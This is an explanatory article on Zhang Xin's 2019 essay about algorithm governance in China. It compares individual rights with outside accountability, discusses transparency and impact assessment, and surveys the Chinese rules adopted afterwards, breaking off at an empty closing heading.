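# Zhang Xin's 2019 essay "From Algorithmic Crisis to Algorithmic Trust"

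## The essay and the harms it diagnoses

Algorithm governance covers the laws, standards, company practices and outside checks that control how organisations build and use software that makes decisions about people. In 2019 Zhang Xin (张欣), a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, published an essay on the subject in the journal of the East China University of Political Science and Law (no. 6, pp. 17–30). The title, 《从算法危机到算法信任:算法治理的多元方案和本土化路径》, means roughly "From Algorithmic Crisis to Algorithmic Trust: Plural Approaches to Algorithm Governance and a Localized Path". Automated decisions harm people in ways that are hard to address through law, and Zhang asks which methods of control would make these decisions trustworthy and which of those methods suit China.

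A search found neither the essay's full text nor its abstract, so this account relies on the title and on citations in a 2025 article by Huang Weiwen (黄伟文), *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust"). Huang cites page 20 of the essay for a standard of trustworthiness, pages 21–22 for individual rights over data and decisions, pages 23–25 for supervision by agencies and other outsiders, and pages 26–30 for the reliability of the technology itself. These citations outline the essay, but they come from a critic who rejects the ideas of trust that the article attributes to Zhang. They also omit pages 17–19, which most likely contain the catalogue of harms, so the cases below come from other writers on the same harms.

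### Automated decisions and the black box

An algorithm is a series of instructions for a computer. Xu Feng (徐凤, 2019) used this definition in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of the AI Algorithmic Black Box"), which appeared around the same time as Zhang's essay. In automated decision-making, an organisation uses such instructions to score or rank people, set prices for them or make other decisions about them, with little or no human judgment in each case.

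A legal commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how the Chinese news app Toutiao selects what to show each user. The software captures what users browse, pools and classifies the records, ranks them, extracts each user's interests and matches new items to those interests. No editor chooses what appears on the screen. A shopping site can use much the same process to set prices, and a food-delivery company can use it to set a rider's route, deadline and fee.

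The person affected sees the result but little of what produced it. Chinese lawyers call such a system an "algorithmic black box" (算法黑箱). Xu uses the term to mean a system that its operator does not disclose and outsiders cannot see into. In *算法“黑箱”的成因、风险及其治理* ("The Algorithmic 'Black Box': Causes, Risks and Governance"), Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun (2020) trace the opacity to the complexity of the technology, a shortage of law and policy, the public's limited understanding of algorithms, companies' weak motive to disclose, and the need to keep the systems secure.

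These causes do not all have the same remedy. A regulator can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but an order cannot make a complicated model simple, and a document does little for a reader who cannot follow it. Xu, whose main example is automated investment advice, accepted a limit of this kind, holding that complete transparency does not exist and that non-disclosure is the rule and disclosure the exception. In Xu's view, people who call for transparency really want a short statement of an algorithm's assumptions, limits, logic, functions, designer and risks, with notice of major changes. Xu still held that people may demand fair treatment from a system even when they cannot learn how it works.

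### Toutiao and the missing rule

Toutiao was also the case that turned algorithms into a political matter in China. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the app in 2012, and by 2016 it was the country's most popular news app. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* in December 2016 that Toutiao was a neutral platform. The founder said that its algorithm matched people with what interested them, and that the company did not want to teach them values and did not need an editor-in-chief. That same month, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial saying that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more (Sheehan 2024).

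In September 2017 the newspaper's website published three articles against recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The first blamed them for the spread of vulgar content, and the second for shutting readers in an "information cocoon", where they meet only views like their own. The third was about copyright and the damage to people who make original work. It ended with a call for self-discipline by companies and better regulation by the government.

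In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Toutiao's managers and reprimanded them for vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its default "Society" feed with one that promoted the party's account of events. In January 2018 ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, held a public event on making algorithms open and transparent, at which a senior engineer explained the basics of the app. In April the regulator still ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The same month, the broadcasting authority permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance app for jokes, and ByteDance's founder apologised in public.

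Some of the complaints had substance, such as state television's accusation that the app showed users dubious medical advertisements. But according to Sheehan, the main motive was that Toutiao had let software decide which stories to feature, when the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that decision. Legal scholars worry about the same kind of accountability problem, though here it was the party that could not find anybody to answer for the result.

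The episode also shows a gap in the law. The state had plenty of power over ByteDance and used it quickly, but it had no general rule on how a company may use an algorithm to sort information or people, which companies could follow in advance and users could invoke afterwards. The E-Commerce Law, already in force when Zhang's essay came out, required sellers who target consumers by their personal characteristics to also offer an untargeted option. The CSIS commentary counts that law and the consumer protection law as the early responses to algorithmic problems. Both deal with buyers and sellers, so they offer little to a reader in an information cocoon or a worker whose shifts are set by a program. The concept of automated decision-making did not enter Chinese legislation until August 2021, with the Personal Information Protection Law.

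Two regulations from the very end of 2019 covered other uses of algorithms. One required labels on false video and audio made with deep learning. The other told platforms to use their recommendation systems to favour "positive" information and to respect users' right to make selections, but didn't explain what that right meant. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the country's first dedicated regulation of recommendation algorithms came into force in 2022. Zhang was therefore comparing methods of control before the legislature had chosen any of them.

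### Three ways to be harmed

The phrase "algorithmic harm" covers situations that call for different remedies. Sometimes the software is faulty. According to the CSIS commentary, testers at a Chinese research centre opened the youth mode of the audio app Dragonfly FM and found links to adult content on its home page. Assuming the company intended youth mode to be suitable for young users, someone had built or maintained it badly, and better engineering would have helped.

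Often, though, the software does exactly what its operator wants. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that when monthly user numbers began to dip, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds, and the numbers recovered. A more accurate model would have made things worse, because it would have found the susceptible users faster.

A person can also be wronged by having no way to question a result, whether or not the result was right. In 2016 a Chinese student died after undergoing a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. In the uproar, the legal academic Liu Deliang argued that neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. His complaint would have stood even if Baidu's rankings had been honest, because nobody outside the company could have confirmed that they were.

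Huang's account of Zhang does not distinguish faulty systems from those that harm by design. On page 20, Huang finds the standard that the whole process, from input data through computation to result, should be trustworthy, so that people can believe the algorithm will not infringe their rights. A price inflated by bad data and a price inflated on purpose would both fail this standard. Its breadth is useful for diagnosis, because a victim seldom knows which of the two has happened, but less useful for choosing a remedy. Huang also reads the essay's last pages as grounding trust in technical performance. If that reading is fair, the remedy would deal with Dragonfly FM's problem but would not affect the team with the sexual content. The inability to contest a result does fit recognisably within the essay, since both approaches Zhang compares, rights for individuals and accountability to outside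 bodies, are ways to make an algorithm's operator answer for what it does.

The commentary from CSIS offers another Chinese classification, which sorts algorithmic harm into labelling, manipulation and discrimination. It describes the dedicated rules as issued on January 4, 2022 and due to take effect on March 1, so it dates from the weeks between, a little over two years after Zhang's essay.

Labelling starts when software builds a profile of a person and attaches tags to it. Companies keep the tags and pass them to one another, so an app that has tagged someone as interested in luxury or pornography keeps supplying more of it. In manipulation, operators use their information advantage to steer what people choose or do. The essay's examples include Toutiao's information cocoons and delivery platforms' dispatch algorithms, which pressed riders so hard that traffic accidents resulted. Its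 main example of discrimination is what Chinese consumers call "big data swindling" (大数据杀熟), in which a seller quotes customers different prices according to their profiles.

Almost every harm on this list comes from software doing what its operator wants. Malfunction hardly appears, and the black box appears as a problem for the law to solve rather than as a separate class of harm. The classification therefore sorts harms by what the operator is doing to people, which distinguishes cases that Zhang's standard, as Huang reports it, groups together.

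It also shows a weakness in any test based on the infringement of rights. The test works for riders, who have legal rights to pay and rest, and for shoppers, who have a right to fair dealing. But the commentary objects to information cocoons because they divide social groups and make it harder to agree on public questions, and it is hard to name an individual whose rights that infringes. The Cyberspace Administration's explanation of the 2022 rules, which the commentary quotes, moves even further from individual rights and puts "ideological security" ahead of fairness and users' interests. An official list of algorithmic harms and a legal scholar's list can overlap considerably but rest on different ideas of who has been harmed.

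### Whether there was a crisis

"Crisis" might mean that the law had not kept up with the harms algorithms caused, or that the public had lost trust in algorithms. The title's move from crisis to trust suggests that Zhang at least partly meant the second, though the word describes the law in 2019 better than it describes public opinion.

Huang mentions no survey or other measure of public opinion in Zhang's essay, and there was little for Zhang to cite. As late as 2022, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua, in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The Algorithm Paradox and Institutional Responses"), described systematic empirical research on algorithms in China as neglected, with existing surveys mostly covering particular issues such as differential pricing and information cocoons. Zhang probably inferred a loss of trust from the harms. That inference is plausible but not certain, since people can dislike what a system does and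 keep using it.

In China, people used algorithmic services widely even as those services drew distrust. Toutiao was the country's most popular news app in the same year that the *People's Daily* criticised it, so the first recorded distrust came from the party. In August 2019, shortly before Zhang's essay appeared, a face-swapping app called Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days, while critics warned about privacy and misinformation. Xu and Cheng found the same pattern in a large survey of Chinese users. Respondents were highly concerned about the risks of algorithms, but the same groups behaved in ways that contradicted their concern, and people weighed their worries against the convenience of recommendations. Whether this continued use amounts to trust or only to a lack of alternatives depends on how one defines trust.

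Later research on consumers casts doubt on a crisis. Sun Yujia, Su Song and Tang Honghong (2023), in *基于信任视角的消费者算法态度研究述评与展望* (a review of research on consumers' attitudes to algorithms), conclude that attitudes have been shifting from aversion towards trust, and that the early findings of aversion no longer fit. They were writing about consumer services after ChatGPT's release, so their conclusion is weak evidence of how Chinese people felt in 2019, or how they feel about a program that a government uses on them.

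Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) measured this last point directly in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* (a study of how the public perceives algorithmic risk in automated administrative decisions). They analysed 9,328 Weibo posts about a 2022 scandal in Henan province, where customers of several rural banks found that their pandemic health codes, which governed whether a person could move about, had turned red. The study found that the public was highly sensitive to algorithmic risk and that attention to the scandal rose suddenly. The tone of the posts was rather negative, and prominent commentators had the most influence on it. People who post about a scandal are not a representative sample of the population, and their grievance was as much against whoever turned the codes red as against the software. Still, a claim about lost trust needs this kind of evidence, and here it came from an abuse of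 government power, whereas the Chinese debate had mostly been about news feeds and shopping prices.

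## Individual rights and outside accountability

Zhang compares two ways to make an operator answer for an automated decision. Individual empowerment (个体赋权) gives people rights over data and decisions and leaves them to use those rights themselves. Under external accountability (外部问责), an expert agency or another outside body checks the operator. Huang doesn't say which foreign laws the essay takes as models, so most of the foreign laws and cases below come from two other Chinese scholars of the time, Xu Feng and Shen Weiwei, neither of whom discusses Zhang. Shen wrote *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle", 2019).

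### Rights that people have to use

An individual right has no effect unless someone uses it. To do so, a person has to suspect that software made a decision, ask the operator about it, get a usable answer, and then persuade the operator, a regulator or a court to change the result.

The best-known model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, correct or delete it, and object to some uses. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, also mentions a right to obtain human intervention, receive an explanation of the decision and challenge it. In 2019 Xu Feng reported that scholars disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit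 score. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

Xu also points to two American credit laws, both still in force. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers see how their credit file affects their score and correct errors in the file, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from using race or sex in the score. Individual rights work unusually well for credit files because a person can recognise a debt that isn't theirs, and removing it can change the score.

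Most automated decisions offer no such starting point. Huang, drawing on the legal scholar Xie Zhengshan, calls it an "illusion of control" to assume that people can manage their own data rationally and independently. They may lack the ability, the model may be too hard to understand, and the operator can claim rights of its own. People may also lack the time or inclination. The users whom Xu Ke and Cheng surveyed worried about algorithms but did nothing about it, so many of them would probably not use a new right.

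Luminate's *The Data Delusion* (2020) recounts how David Carroll, a professor of media design, used British data protection law to seek the data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held about him. He hoped his file would show what the company's kind of profiling does to democracy. He later challenged the company's liquidation, citing the public interest in accountability and independent oversight, and lost. The law gave him a claim to his own data, but the harm he cared about was collective. A reader in an information cocoon would have the same problem.

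Some private-law scholars would keep individual claims but change what the claimant must prove. *算法规制的私法进路* ("The Private Law Approach to Algorithmic Regulation", 2021) treats the operator as a kind of trustee that owes diligence, loyalty and disclosure to the people whose data it uses. A customer would then need to show that the company had put its own interest first, which is easier than showing how the model worked, though someone would still have to bring the case. Xu Ke and Cheng propose moving from algorithmic transparency to "algorithmic literacy", which would help people understand algorithms but wouldn't give them more time.

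### Examination by outsiders

External accountability starts by requiring the operator to do something, for example keep records, file a description of the system or submit it to a test. An outsider then examines the system. If the outsider finds a fault, a regulator can order a correction, fine the operator or take the system off the market. This process can happen without the knowledge of the people affected.

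By 2019, outside checks on algorithms had gone furthest in finance. Xu Feng describes a three-stage test that South Korea introduced in 2016 for robo-advisers, programs that give automated investment advice. Examiners checked how stable the algorithm was, what returns it produced and whether the whole system was secure. Australian guidance required firms to document their test plans, the results, the defects they found and how they fixed them. Since January 2017, the United States has required the people mainly responsible for designing share-trading algorithms to pass an examination and register as securities traders. Registration gives the regulator a person to hold responsible, and the party could not find such a person at Toutiao.

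Government algorithms have been harder to open to outside scrutiny. A bill introduced in New York City in 2017 would have made city agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and let the public test them. By Xu's account, the council removed that requirement before passing the bill and set up a task force instead. The task force reported in November 2019.

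Outsiders also need access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin defendant Eric Loomis objected that the court had sentenced him using a commercial program's estimate of his risk of reoffending, and he wanted to inspect the algorithm. The state's supreme court ruled that using the score did not violate due process because it was only one factor, and told judges to explain their reasons and beware of bias in such scores. It did not make the company reveal its code or even explain the design in ordinary language. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stands. If a court won't make a company disclose a trade secret when a person's liberty is at stake, an auditor without legal powers has little chance of seeing it. Employees often know what a filing leaves out, and *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, a note in the *California Law Review*,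 adds whistleblowing to the usual remedy of compulsory disclosure.

Expertise is perhaps an easier problem than independence, since regulators can hire specialists and, as Xu observes, also learn about the technology by reading companies' filings. Xu wants academic and non-profit bodies to join in, and cites a German group, founded by technologists and journalists, that monitors algorithmic decisions affecting public life. Such a group can embarrass a company but can't order it to open its records. An agency can, but it answers to a government with its own aims. When the government itself runs the system, as with the Henan health codes, the body overseeing it may be another department of the same government.

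### An invented hotel booking

Suppose a hotel site charges Ms Lin, a returning customer, 420 yuan for a room and offers a new customer the same room on the same night for 350. The site's software has learned from past sales that returning customers seldom compare prices, and Ms Lin doesn't know that anyone pays less.

If she asks for an explanation, the site may tell her that her booking history raised the price or, if it is less candid, list "demand, season and account information", which is true but useless to her. Neither answer has to mention the 350 yuan, and neither lowers her bill. At best, she now has grounds to complain about 70 yuan, but few people would spend an afternoon doing so. Over 100,000 such bookings, the site would take in an extra 7 million yuan.

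A right to refuse personalised pricing works faster. The site must quote her a price that ignores her history, and if that price is 350 yuan, she saves 70 and learns how much extra she was paying as a returning customer. But the site decides its ordinary price, so it could set that at 420 and call 350 a welcome offer for newcomers, and her refusal would gain her nothing. Returning customers who never refuse keep paying 420 in both cases.

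Public disclosure would reach those customers too. If the site had to announce that booking history affects prices, some people would log out or open new accounts, and journalists would start comparing quotes. The announcement would not have to state how much prices differ. The source code might not show this either, because it may only train a model on sales data, and the 20 per cent markup would then result from what the model learned.

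An outside auditor could measure the price difference by setting up several hundred pairs of accounts, identical except that one of each pair had past bookings, and requesting the same room from both at the same moment. If the accounts with past bookings consistently got prices about 20 per cent higher, a regulator could order the site to change the model and refund everyone. Internal messages might show whether managers had wanted this result. But deciding whether a discount for newcomers is unfair would still take a legal rule, and the test would miss an error peculiar to Ms Lin's account, such as a stranger's bookings mixed in with hers.

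### Whether two imperfect methods add up

Zhang's title refers to "plural approaches", and Huang presents outside supervision as an answer to the shortcomings of individual rights. The argument for combining the two methods depends on the premise that they fail in different circumstances, since two weak methods won't necessarily be effective together. If a company can use trade secrecy against both customers and auditors, outside supervision adds little to individual rights.

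In the hotel case, individual rights and outside audits mostly complement each other. The audit finds a pattern that no single customer could see, while Ms Lin's request can reveal a mistake that would be lost in the audit's averages. Complaints also help an auditor decide where to look. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) gives a stronger reason for having both, based on what people want when they object to automated decisions. Some want to prevent error and bias, which calls for systematic oversight. Others object to having no say, or to getting no reason that could justify the result, and even an accurate audit doesn't meet that objection if they have no part in it. Kaminski therefore argues for combining individual rights with systemic regulation, while accepting that the two will sometimes conflict.

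Later Chinese writers have reached similar conclusions. Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* ("The Public Governance of Algorithmic Bias"), find that government, companies and civil society have each made only limited progress, and want them to work together. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (an article on the legal risks of digital government supervision), recommends explanation, disclosure, audit trails and a right to refuse automated decisions when government uses algorithms. The commentary that CSIS translated is more selective, recommending that the method depend on the type and severity of the harm. This is better advice than applying every method to every case, since a poor film recommendation, for example, doesn't need an audit.

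### Transparency to whom, of what, and when

Both methods need information from the operator, and "transparency" can refer to different ways of supplying it. People who disagree about transparency are often thinking of different disclosures. A company might publish its source code before launch, give a customer the reasons for one price after a complaint, or show its training data to a regulator who must keep it secret.

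Shen attacks a narrow version of transparency, in which operators disclose source code, input data and outputs in advance. Shen argues that this often isn't feasible. An airport that published its method for picking passengers for extra searches would help terrorists avoid them. Google once disclosed how its PageRank system ordered search results, then made it secret again after junk sites used the information to climb the rankings. Disclosure can also expose personal data and trade secrets. Shen allows exceptions, notably voting machines, where voters can't use knowledge of the code to change the count and officials can guard against hackers.

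Shen also argues that disclosure is often unnecessary because it doesn't produce understanding. Judges and ordinary users can't read code. Large systems combine many modules whose interactions surprise even engineers, and a model that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone reads the disclosure. A company can also bury the important facts under useless ones. Even experts can miss faults in code they can read. The Heartbleed security flaw sat in open-source software for two years before anyone found it. Publishing a rule also doesn't prove that the operator followed it, so a passenger pulled aside for a search may still wonder whether the program or a guard chose them.

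Shen therefore prefers to assign legal responsibility after the fact, based on what a system did. The main example is file-sharing software. American courts came to focus more on whether a company had contributed to copyright infringement than on whether its network ran through a central server. Shen argues that this approach spares regulators from studying technical details that may not matter, and that consequences are easier to establish once they have happened.

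The case against publishing code as a general rule is persuasive, but some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Shen cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, as proof that some algorithms are unknowable. The theorem shows that no single procedure can answer such questions about what a program does for every possible program, but an auditor can still test one hotel site. *Loomis* is also an awkward example for Shen's point that a defendant could still doubt whether the court had applied a published rule. As Xu Feng reports it, Loomis complained that he could not inspect the algorithm at all.

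The file-sharing comparison has a larger problem. Film studios could see that people were copying their films, but Ms Lin can't see the 350 yuan, and nobody can hold the site responsible for a harm that nobody has noticed. Holding an operator accountable afterwards requires evidence, and someone must require the operator to keep it beforehand. The measures Shen favours include audits, explanations and testing, which many people would call transparency. Shen also mentions cryptographic commitments, which let an operator fix a secret rule in advance and later prove that it used that rule. This would address the passenger's suspicion without helping the terrorist, but it is a precaution taken before any harm occurs.

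Xu Feng has similar doubts but supports more disclosure. Xu thinks algorithms should generally stay undisclosed, but the public may demand openness from those with a monopoly position, because people can't go elsewhere, and from publicly funded ones that provide general services, because taxpayers paid for them. A company accused of discrimination need not publish its algorithm, but it can't withhold it from a judge. Xu prefers short statements to code. For example, American guidance on robo-advisers asked firms to disclose, among other things, whether an outside company had supplied the algorithm and might profit from its advice, information an investor can act on without understanding any mathematics.

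Companies would also file their systems' logic and main parameters with a regulator, which would have to keep them confidential, partly to stop rival firms from all copying one successful strategy and moving the market together. Xu left open whether customers should have a right to an explanation, but held that designers owe one to public authorities. Xu's position is therefore closer to external accountability than to individual empowerment. Technical progress has since weakened part of the case for caution. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency"), argues that rapid advances in explainable AI have made it more practical to explain opaque algorithms, and that transparency also has value in itself, as a protection of freedom and dignity. An proposes layered obligations, from soft norms to strict ones.

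Huang cites no passage in which Zhang takes a side on transparency, so Zhang's position in this debate can only be inferred. Shen would mostly judge a system by its effects, whereas Zhang's standard of a trustworthy process requires somebody to examine how the system works. An expert agency could do this instead of the public, by reading a company's files in confidence. Zhang's interest in outside supervisors also suggests a position close to Xu's. Shen's objection about understanding still applies, since an agency can't vouch for every step of a process that its own experts can't follow. Huang raises much the same difficulty and concludes that trust can't depend on complete knowledge of the process.

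## The proposed Chinese path and the rules that followed

Zhang's localized path (本土化路径) would adapt methods of control, including foreign ones, to Chinese law, institutions and industry. The essay most likely describes this path in its last pages, which Huang interprets as basing trust on technical performance. Huang adds that, on this view, the law could require suppliers to guarantee their algorithms' performance, much as work-safety law holds employers responsible for safe production.

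The supplier would then carry the main duty, probably from before launch until the system is retired, and a regulator would enforce it. Huang doesn't say what other duties Zhang proposed, or which features of China Zhang cited as reasons to depart from foreign models.

Other Chinese proposals of the period also assigned specific responsibilities. In *算法歧视消费者* ("Algorithmic Discrimination against Consumers"), Li Dan (2021) proposes that consumers be able to opt out and be encouraged to challenge decisions. Companies would appoint algorithm advisers and explain their systems, trade associations would review algorithms to prevent discrimination, and agencies would punish it when it occurred. The associations look like the weakest part of this plan, since they usually depend on their members for money and have few penalties harsher than expulsion.

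### Zhang's 2021 article on impact assessment

In 2021 Zhang further developed one tool, the algorithmic impact assessment, in 《算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案》 (roughly "How Algorithmic Impact Assessment Works, and a Plan for China"), which draws on American and Canadian practice. The assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects, with measures to reduce any harm identified.

Canada requires its federal departments to conduct such reviews. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The score places the system at one of four levels, and a human must make the final decision at the top two. The department then publishes the results. In the United States, a 2019 bill would have required large companies to assess their high-risk systems under Federal Trade Commission rules, but Congress never passed it.

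The Canadian rule applies to the government and the American bill would have applied to companies, so anyone adapting them for China had to decide whom to cover. The Personal Information Protection Law, which China passed a few months after Zhang's article, covers both government and companies. Article 55 requires an organisation to carry out an assessment before it uses personal information for automated decisions. Under Article 56, the assessment must examine whether the organisation's purpose and methods are lawful and necessary, how they affect people, and whether its safeguards match the risk. The organisation must keep the report for at least three years.

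China Justice Observer objects that the law does not make clear when platforms must assess their algorithms, whether they must publish the reports, or how they would be liable. The first objection is weak because Article 55 requires an assessment for automated decision-making. The second is stronger, since Chinese users have no right to see a platform's report, whereas Canadians can read the assessment of a federal system. On liability, Article 69 makes an organisation prove that it was not at fault if its data handling has infringed someone's rights and caused damage, but the victim must still show the damage.

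Companies have to do much of the assessment themselves because, as *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) points out, it requires expertise and information that only a system's creators have. They also have an obvious incentive to find few problems. Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi (2024), in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (a study of impact assessment in practice), found that Chinese assessments covered too broad a range of systems and used methods that were not transparent enough. The three researchers, who work at a state institute, propose sorting systems by initial risk and concentrating on complex machine learning. Assessors would then check the input data, the system's goals and results, the arrangements for human intervention, and how the company responds when people exercise their rights.

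Assessment of generative AI has taken a different direction. Rules in force since August 2023 require a safety assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and in February 2024 a national standards committee published requirements for training data, models and safety measures. Jia Kai, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* (on the logic of algorithm safety and impact assessment), notes that the document is not binding but calls it the first in which a national body set out the content and standards of such an assessment. Its list of risks puts content that violates "core socialist values" before discrimination, and a company could avoid the first risk while still treating its users badly.

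### What China adopted

By 2025 China had adopted some version of most of the tools scholars were discussing in 2019. The table compares the rules with those tools because Huang doesn't give Zhang's wording of each recommendation.

| Tool | Chinese rule | Who must act, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and refusal | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The organisation, when a person whom a decision seriously affects asks | Adopted |
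| Public transparency | Article 24 and the 2022 recommendation rules | The provider, while the service runs | Partly adopted |
| Impact assessment | Articles 55 and 56 | The organisation, before it uses the data | Partly adopted; no duty to publish |
| Filing with a regulator | 2022 recommendation rules | The provider, within ten working days of launch | Adopted for services that can sway the public |
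| Outside audit | 2025 rules on data-protection audits | Large data holders, at least every two years; they may audit themselves unless the regulator orders otherwise | Partly adopted |
| Industry self-regulation | 2022 recommendation rules | Companies and trade associations, by choice | Partly adopted |

The penalties vary widely. A serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. Under the recommendation rules, a provider that fails to file its algorithm or publish how it works can be fined at most 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The regulator's power to suspend a service, which ByteDance had already experienced, probably worries companies more.

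### The transparency duty

Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. An Jincheng argues that this duty is too general and abstract and leaves key questions unanswered.

An's survey of explanation techniques includes some that describe the whole model, such as which factors it uses and how heavily it weighs them, and others that explain one person's result. For example, if a bank's software rejects a credit-card application, the bank can change the figures slightly, one at a time, until the software accepts it, and then tell the applicant what made the difference. A regulator looking for discrimination would find a description of the whole model more useful, while the applicant would probably prefer an explanation of their own result. Article 24 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision has a major impact on them, but it doesn't specify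 which kind the bank must give or what counts as a major impact.

An also criticises lawmakers for wavering over how binding transparency should be. The internet regulator issued draft recommendation rules for comment in August 2021 (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2021). By An's account, both this draft and the guiding opinions of that September made transparency compulsory, but the final rules only "encourage" providers to make their ranking and selection rules more transparent. Some transparency is still compulsory, however, because Article 16 of the final rules obliges providers to tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms.

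An would replace the general duty with rules of three strengths. The weakest would cover the choice of model and the release of source code, since the law shouldn't favour one technology over another. A company could decline to follow these rules if it gave its reasons, an idea An takes from Britain's 1992 code on corporate governance. The middle rules would apply where an explanation depends on technical detail, and would require the company to follow a fixed procedure but let it decide how much to disclose. The strictest rules would cover duties that need no special technology, and companies that broke them could face fines, punitive damages or void contracts. The duty to tell people that an algorithm made the decision seems to belong here, because An complains that companies ignore it for lack of serious penalties.

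This is more precise than Article 24, and it accounts for some models being harder to explain than others. It is weakest for the middle group, because the company, which knows the system best, also has the most to hide, and a fixed procedure won't necessarily make it candid.

### Unequal prices

Chinese law restricts personalised pricing but doesn't ban it outright. Article 24 prohibits "unreasonable" differences in price and other terms, and the recommendation rules apply the same test to differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. Neither text defines "unreasonable".

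Antitrust guidelines from February 2021 accept offers to new users within a reasonable period as a legitimate reason for a dominant company to charge different prices. If the invented hotel site dominated its market, it could use this defence against Ms Lin, who paid more as a returning customer. A 2024 consumer protection regulation forbids sellers to charge different prices for the same thing on the same terms without consumers' knowledge. A site that hid its price differences could still argue that a first booking and a tenth are not on the same terms.

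*算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* ("Types of Algorithmic Fairness and Their Realisation in Institutions") finds Chinese fairness rules unsystematic and hard to apply. It recommends lists of protected characteristics for different settings and a consistent test for discrimination. These lists would help most where software treats people differently because of their sex or ethnicity. They are unlikely to include booking history, so pricing would still need its own rule.

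### Pledges, certificates and publicity

In industry self-regulation, companies adopt rules, pledges or standards that the law doesn't require. China had many such measures when Zhang was writing. In May 2019 a Beijing research academy published AI principles backed by leading universities and companies, and soon afterwards an industry alliance circulated a draft pledge, but neither document included penalties for violations.

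In March 2019, regulators invited app companies to seek a certificate for how they handled personal data, and encouraged search engines and app stores to recommend certified apps. The prospect of more downloads gave companies a stronger reason to comply than a promise would. But the certificate covered only data handling, so a certified app could still use the data to overcharge its regular customers.

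*China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* describes a move from soft law of this kind to binding rules. The recommendation rules kept a place for self-regulation by encouraging trade associations to set standards and guide their members. Publicity has sometimes led companies to change their behavior without any legal duty to do so. After the press reported that the delivery company Meituan was pressuring its riders with impossible deadlines, the company disclosed and improved the algorithm to protect its image, although An thinks it would have been difficult to hold Meituan legally responsible. Publicity would do little for people whose complaints never get national press coverage.

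The regulator is also closely involved in Chinese self-regulation. In March 2025 the internet regulator organised a session in Nanning where platforms described their efforts to make algorithms "good". Li Zhengwei, Lei Miaoxin and Zhou Shixing (2025), in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* ("What Kind of Internet Algorithms Do We Need Today?"), report figures given by the head of the social network Weibo. The number of topics hosted by media organisations in its top ten searches had risen 90 per cent in the second half of 2024, and 96 per cent of the year's trending current-affairs topics came from the media. These figures show that Weibo promotes established outlets, but not whether it treats its users more fairly.

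### What is local about the rules

The rights in Article 24 are the least distinctively Chinese part of the system, closely resembling the GDPR's protections against automated decisions. China's E-Commerce Law had already given shoppers an untargeted option. The recommendation rules depart further from foreign models. Sheehan reports that platforms must promote "positive energy" and let staff intervene in trending topics to make them conform to "mainstream value orientations". This provides the human editing that the party had found missing at Toutiao. The rules also protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by software.

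The algorithm registry (算法备案) is another departure. Providers whose services can affect public opinion or mobilise people must file the type of algorithm, its field of use and a report on their own security assessment. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms, with short descriptions from companies including ByteDance and Meituan. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, extended filing to companies that supply the underlying technology. A filing gives the regulator a named company to question, but because the filing requirement depends on influence over the public, it may not cover a pricing model that costs customers millions.

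Later Chinese writers disagree about this way of building a system. A 2026 Wuhan University report on AI legislation around the world, *全球人工智能治理的立法观察经验与展望*, warns that the GDPR's strictness may curb innovation and offers China's registry and safety assessments as a model of adaptable regulation. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, defended China's "small, fast and targeted" rules in the *China Daily* in April 2026, but expected a more comprehensive framework to follow. By contrast, Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), on making trustworthiness the aim of AI law, finds gaps and duplication among rules scattered across many laws and calls for a single AI statute.

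The two positions are compatible to a degree. Narrow rules let China act on recommendation algorithms years before it could have agreed on a general law, but each rule addressed the problem that had officials' attention at the time. Enforcement has followed a similar pattern. Xu Ke and Cheng describe a special campaign on algorithms in 2022, and the regulator began another in November 2024 that targeted information cocoons, riders' deadlines and price discrimination. Campaigns can correct problems quickly, but companies may reasonably wonder how closely anyone will check after a campaign ends.

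### Algorithms that the state uses

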